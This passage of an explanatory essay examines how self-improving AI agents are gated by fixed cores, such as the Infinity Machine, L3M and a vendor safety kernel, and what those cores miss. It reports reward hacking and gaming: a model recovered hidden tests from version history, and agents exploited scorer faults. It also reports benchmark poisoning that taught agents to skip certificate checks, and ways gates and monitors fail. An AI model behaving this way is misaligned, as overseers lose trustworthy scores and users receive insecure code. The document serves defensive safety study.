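The meta agents got better at making improvements. They wrote themselves a memory and a tool for tracking scores. The team then took meta agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and had them improve an agent that grades solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, these meta agents produced graders that scored 0.63, while the original meta agent's graders scored 0. As such a system gets better at improving agents, it also gets better at finding whatever its gate accepts.

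Zhang and colleagues kept the scoring and the method for choosing parent agents fixed, partly for safety. But they describe this as a limit on full self-modification and have begun experiments that let agents change how parents are chosen.

Fixed scoring code can still produce misleading scores if the agent can find the answers. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) found that both systems hid the tests and reference solutions from the agent but left them in the version history of the task files. In trial runs, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched that history and recovered them. The scoring code worked as designed, but the scores no longer measured programming skill.

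Some later agents change themselves too quickly for a core to run a long benchmark before each change takes effect. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one such agent, Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools while working on a task. The core has to inspect each new tool directly or limit what any tool can do.

### The Infinity Machine's core

The Infinity Machine, the research agent whose kernel rejects any edit to a kernel file, has a more careful gate than either of these systems. Its designer put whatever the agent may have good reason to change, such as prompts, tools, notes and the meta agent's procedure, in an editable part called the genome. The kernel, which is the fixed core, holds anything that would let the agent change its own grade.

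The kernel holds the scoring programs, the private tests, the archive and the budget. Agents work in containers that have no network access by default and contain no kernel code, private tests or credentials. The kernel scores each solution in a separate container and keeps its own record of the agent's tool calls. The trick from the hallucination experiment would be much harder here because the kernel never relies on the agent's account of what it did.

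A proposed edit to the genome has to pass four checks:

1. It changes at most 12 files, all of them in the genome.
2. The new version's average score doesn't fall by more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, on either of two sets of programming tasks. One set has three tasks and the other, which is held out, has two.
3. The new version costs at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current one.
4. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the edit waits for a person to review it.

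The first check is strict and easy to verify. The second rests on five small tasks, each run once. The third compares each version only with its predecessor, so five accepted edits in a row could raise the cost to about 7.6 times the original (1.5⁵). Milawa avoids such drift by measuring every new checker against the original one, and a builder could likewise compare each version's cost with that of the original version.

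The gate has hardly been tested on real edits. *Infinity Machine* reports only one edit that the system derived from its own experience and submitted. The edit added four pieces of advice drawn from 16 earlier runs, such as not repeating searches that had already failed. The average score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on the first set of tasks and stayed at 1 on the held-out set, but the gate rejected the edit because the cost doubled. All the research results came from the original genome. One rejected edit is too little evidence to judge whether the gate would stop a harmful one.

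Agents exploited faults in the scoring programs four times, usually within one iteration. In one task, they had to build the smallest neural network that could add two ten-digit numbers. They had already built one with five adjustable parameters, then "reduced" it to one parameter by writing the other four into the program as constants, which the scorer didn't count. In two of the four cases, the agents described the loophole in their own notes or messages, so reading those is an easy way to find such faults.

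In another mode, an agent writes the scoring program, and the kernel and other agents check it. One of these tasks was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the best known design used 180. The scoring was backwards. The known design scored 0.45, and a better one with 179 comparisons would have scored 0.36. The kernel ran eight test cases and another agent wrote 23 files designed to fool the scorer, but these checks only showed that the scorer rejected invalid designs. None tested whether it gave the better of two valid designs a higher score.

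### How L3M limits new tools

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software developed at Amazon that connects a language model to files, networks and other agents. The software prevents any tool from reaching anything the agent couldn't already reach, but doesn't try to judge whether a new tool is an improvement.

A person first writes a grant, which lists the agent's permissions, such as the folders it may change and the websites it may contact. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each permission in the grant. A token is a value that only one module in the program can create. Every operation on a file, a network or a process requires the matching token as an input, so code without a network token can't contain a valid request to a website.

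L3M is written in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a theorem prover, and agents write their new tools in Lean too. Adding a tool takes these steps:

1. The agent writes the program and declares which kinds of access it uses.
2. L3M checks the form of the source text before compiling it, because compiling Lean can itself run code. The program must be a single expression without certain features.
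3. Lean's type checker confirms that the program uses only the access it declares. L3M also rejects unsafe code, added axioms and home-made tokens.
4. L3M offers the tool to the model only if the agent's tokens cover the declared access.

Suppose an agent writes a tool that counts comments marking unfinished work in a folder of source code. The tool needs only permission to read files. If the agent adds a line that sends the result to a website, the type checker rejects the program. If the agent also declares network access but has no network token, L3M won't offer the tool. As in proof-carrying code, the trusted side only checks what the untrusted side writes, but it checks a type instead of a proof.

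Eisenach and colleagues proved properties of individual checks in the code that L3M runs:

| What they proved | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|
| A file tool can't name a path outside the agent's folders | Links inside a folder that lead elsewhere, which L3M checks at run time |
| An agent can't give a new agent more authority than it has, or extend its own | Permissions that a person adds later |
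| L3M creates a token only for a permission in the grant | Forged tokens, which a check at build time is meant to prevent |
| An agent and the agents it creates can't spend more than their shared budget | Later loans and repayments, since the proof covers one round of lending |
| An accepted tool directly names only permitted functions | How Lean processes the source, and the code that carries out each operation |
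| By default, an action that can't be undone and that no token limits always goes to a reviewer | Whether the reviewer decides correctly |
| L3M can restore a file to its contents before a recorded edit | Faults in Git, the version-control program that stores the old contents |

L3M's TCB is much larger than these checks. It includes the person who writes the grant and answers approval requests, L3M's settings and record of grants, Lean's kernel and compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, Git and three other standard programs, a list of certificate authorities, and the model provider's interface. Lean deserves particular attention after the soundness bugs of summer 2026, because L3M runs it on source text that an untrusted agent wrote.

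Eisenach and colleagues also list the limits of their claims. They haven't proved a safety theorem for a whole session and only argue that the separate checks work together. They also haven't proved that malicious Lean source can't affect the computer while L3M loads it. The theorems limit what an action can do, but they don't establish that the model should have taken the action or that the code it wrote is correct. An agent allowed to read a key and publish files can leak the key by publishing it in a file. Their argument doesn't cover an agent with the most powerful permission, an unrestricted shell.

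The limits also reduce what agents can do. The team ran 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, and gave the model three attempts at each:

| Set-up | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, with all permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |
| L3M without a shell or self-written tools | 24.3% |

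The team points out that L3M without a shell still achieved about two thirds of the rate it achieved with one. The number of passes fell more sharply, from 34 to 18. Some of the gap between L3M and Claude Code is probably unrelated to permissions, because the team hadn't tuned L3M. Self-written tools added less than three percentage points. Having a second model review every shell command didn't noticeably change the success rate, but it increased model calls by about 85%.

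### Comparing the two designs

The Infinity Machine tests whether a change keeps the agent's performance up, while L3M checks what a change can reach. They therefore treat the same proposal differently:

| Proposed change | Infinity Machine | L3M |
|---|---|---|
| An edit to the grader | Rejected, because a kernel file differs | Impossible, if the grader is outside the agent's grant |
| A tool that needs a forbidden network connection | Fails in a container without a network | Not offered to the model |
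| A safe tool that makes the agent slower and worse | Rejected, if the five tasks reveal it | Accepted |
| An instruction that teaches the agent a bad habit | Accepted, unless scores or costs get worse | Allowed, in the agent's own copy of its instructions |

A builder could combine L3M's tokens, to limit access, with a separate grader, to compare versions. Eisenach and colleagues recommend something close to this for agents that rewrite L3M itself. A change that breaks one of L3M's theorems won't compile, but an agent could get it to compile by weakening the theorem. They would therefore put the theorem statements and the scoring under a grant that the rewriting agent doesn't have. So far they report no measured gains from agents improving themselves in L3M.

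### A vendor's test of its own kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) describe a product of their company, ARYA Labs, in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*. Their kernel runs as a separate process and must approve every consequential action of an AI system, including changes to the system's own code. If the kernel is unreachable, the action is blocked, and the AI system won't start without the kernel.

The company tested the kernel on a replica of a self-improving system it runs in production. It built an adversary that repeatedly tried to rewrite the protected core and mixed in harmless changes to other modules. The kernel blocked all 704 attempts to rewrite the core and allowed all 296 harmless changes. After an operator set the system's permitted autonomy to zero, the kernel blocked another 300 changes, including 91 harmless ones.

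The company wrote the adversary, so those 704 attempts aren't a random sample of what a real attacker would do. If they were, they would put the failure rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But an attacker who finds one gap will use it every time. The test shows that the kernel consistently applied one rule, that changes to the core need an operator's authorisation. It assumed that the adversary couldn't read the operator's signing key or alter the settings of a helper process. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that they haven't commissioned an outside team to attack the kernel. They also didn't confirm that the approved changes took effect.

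They proved that one small function, which decides whether to let a request through after earlier failures, refuses when it should. They tested the code that checks signatures and applies policy, but did not prove it correct. Their earlier translation of the kernel from Python to Rust shows how tests can miss differences. Both versions gave identical output on 1,000 test requests, but daily comparisons after deployment soon found nine differences.

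The kernel also has no formal policy yet on which changes outside the core are acceptable, so an edit that makes an ordinary module dangerous could pass as easily as the 296 harmless ones.

### Poisoning the benchmark

Roesner and Kohno asked what an attacker could do by supplying only the benchmark, without touching the agent or its core. They took the idea from Thompson's compiler attack. They targeted the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). SICA repeatedly revises the instructions of its best version so far. Before it adopts a revision, a committee of three language-model reviewers examines the change.

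The main experiment used the certificate check that a program normally makes when it connects to a website over HTTPS, to confirm that the site isn't an impostor. The poisoned benchmark had five tasks, each asking for a program to fetch a web page. Every test server had a certificate that nobody had vouched for, so a program passed only if it skipped the check. In the clean version, the servers had valid certificates.

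After each system had evolved for 4 to 12 generations, Roesner and Kohno gave the resulting agent ten ordinary tasks, three times each. The tasks used public websites with valid certificates, so there was no reason to skip checking them.

| System | Model | Solutions that skipped the check (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30, in two runs |
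| Darwin Gödel Machine, with altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30, in one run |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 |

In the control runs with the clean benchmark, no agent skipped the check. The poisoned agents also skipped it when fetching a page was a minor part of a larger job, such as looking up a city's coordinates. In those tests, 10 to 15 of every 15 solutions were vulnerable.

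The Darwin Gödel Machine was vulnerable only after the researchers changed one of its prompts, which a real attacker couldn't have done. The original prompt tells the system to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks. Its designers wanted to discourage overfitting, and Roesner and Kohno believe it protected against poisoning by accident. The altered prompt encouraged tools that produce reusable code. With Qwen, the system built a tool that wrote page-fetching code with the check turned off, and used it almost every time. With gpt-oss-120b, it built similar tools but never used them.

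SICA's reviewers didn't stop the attack. In the runs with Qwen, all three reviewers endorsed skipping the check everywhere, and their objections were about complexity and testing. In the run with Claude, the agent called the instruction bad security practice and proposed limiting it. The committee replied only that the guidance should be simpler, and the instruction stayed. The researchers later added a reviewer whose only job was to veto insecure changes. It approved the first insecure change, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, but insisted on a safe version in the next generation.

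To find out whether the habit would fade, the researchers let one poisoned agent from each system keep evolving on other benchmarks:

| Benchmark for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned one again | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| The clean version | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| A general security benchmark with one added certificate task | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
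| One designed to remove this habit | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The clean benchmark didn't help because programs that skip the check also pass when the certificates are valid. The last benchmark worked better, but designing it required already knowing what was wrong. Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA kept a version that applied in special cases, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept the old tool and added a safe one.

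The experiments were small, with one or two runs for each combination, and the benchmarks contained only poisoned tasks. Nobody knows whether a few such tasks hidden among hundreds would have the same effect. Some other flaws, including a hidden backdoor, were hard to transfer, and two others partly worked. In one of those two, the agents learned to accept data without checking its digital signature, and did so in 15 to 43 of 48 solutions.

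### Why an untouched core doesn't help

The attack works without changing the code that runs the tests, calculates the scores or chooses parents. The scores were accurate, since the new versions did pass more tests. But the premise that the gate accepts only safe versions was false, because the gate accepted versions for scoring higher, and the attacker had chosen tests on which a higher score didn't mean a better agent.

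Applying the procedure for drawing the TCB's boundary would have revealed the problem. A hostile benchmark supplier could break the property that the agent's programs always verify certificates, so the benchmark and its supplier belong in the TCB. Storing the benchmark inside the core or signing it prevents later changes but does not remove any poisoned tasks already in it. Someone has to examine the tasks and ask what an agent would learn from passing them.

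Neither the Infinity Machine's gate nor L3M's checks would reliably catch the habit of skipping certificate checks. The gate's five tasks are reading a table from a text file, finding short routes, colouring graphs, merging intervals and packing bins. None involves a website, so an instruction to skip certificate checks would probably leave all five scores unchanged. L3M lets an agent edit its own instructions. L3M's own connections should remain safe because they go through trusted code, but no theorem covers the programs that the agent writes for other people.

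The builder can add tests that the benchmark's supplier doesn't control, but they have to resemble the agent's real work. The certificate task that the researchers added to the general security benchmark didn't mention HTTPS. The poisoned agent often solved it safely and then went back to skipping the check elsewhere. Ordinary security scanners would be more useful against this flaw, because they can recognise code that turns certificate checks off. The builder could make a scanner's rejection final, regardless of test scores.

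### What the core can bound

A core can reliably limit an agent's access. If the agent's container has no credentials and no route to the internet, a poisoned prompt can't add them. The limit has to cover every tool, including those the agent writes later, and places that look harmless but where secrets accumulate, such as the version history in Hyperagents.

A fixed core can also limit spending, though not exactly. The Infinity Machine compares an agent's costs with its $4 limit before each model call, and one run ended at $4.15 because its last call took it over the limit. L3M counts model calls instead of money, so a call with a very long input counts the same as a short one.

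Control over installation means that no edit takes effect without passing the gate and that the core has a record of each edit. This matters most when something goes wrong, because people can use the record to find the version in which a bad habit first appeared and restore the one before it. For a poisoned agent, this is a better remedy than further evolution. The original agents in the experiments never skipped the certificate check in comparable tests, so restoring them would have removed that habit completely. The owner would also have to discard every descendant of the poisoned version. Restoring an old version doesn't recall messages the agent has sent or repair programs that other people have installed.

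The core can't check the judgement in the model's weights. None of the agents described here modifies its model, but the choice of model can affect the result. The same poisoned benchmark and altered prompt produced 30 vulnerable solutions with one model and none with another. If a provider replaces the model behind its interface, the agent's behaviour can change without any edit for the gate to examine. A builder who runs the model locally can at least fix its weights and treat a new model as a change that needs testing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagine future versions that rewrite their own training programs, which would make model changes routine and leave only test results for the gate to check.

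The core also can't prevent harm that the agent's permissions allow. An agent that may edit a program can add a flaw to it, and one that may send email can send a false message to a customer. Narrower permissions reduce this kind of harm, but the Terminal-Bench results show how much useful work an agent may be unable to do without a shell.

The warehouse vehicle's decision module gives it a protection that most software agents lack. If someone supplied poisoned simulations, the agent could learn to write planners that pass too close to people, and the gate might accept such a planner because it scores well. The decision module would still brake, because it measures the clear distance itself and its rule doesn't depend on the simulations. A company that uses an agent to write web software has no equally simple way to measure whether the next program is safe, so it needs people or independent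 tools to inspect the code before anyone runs it.
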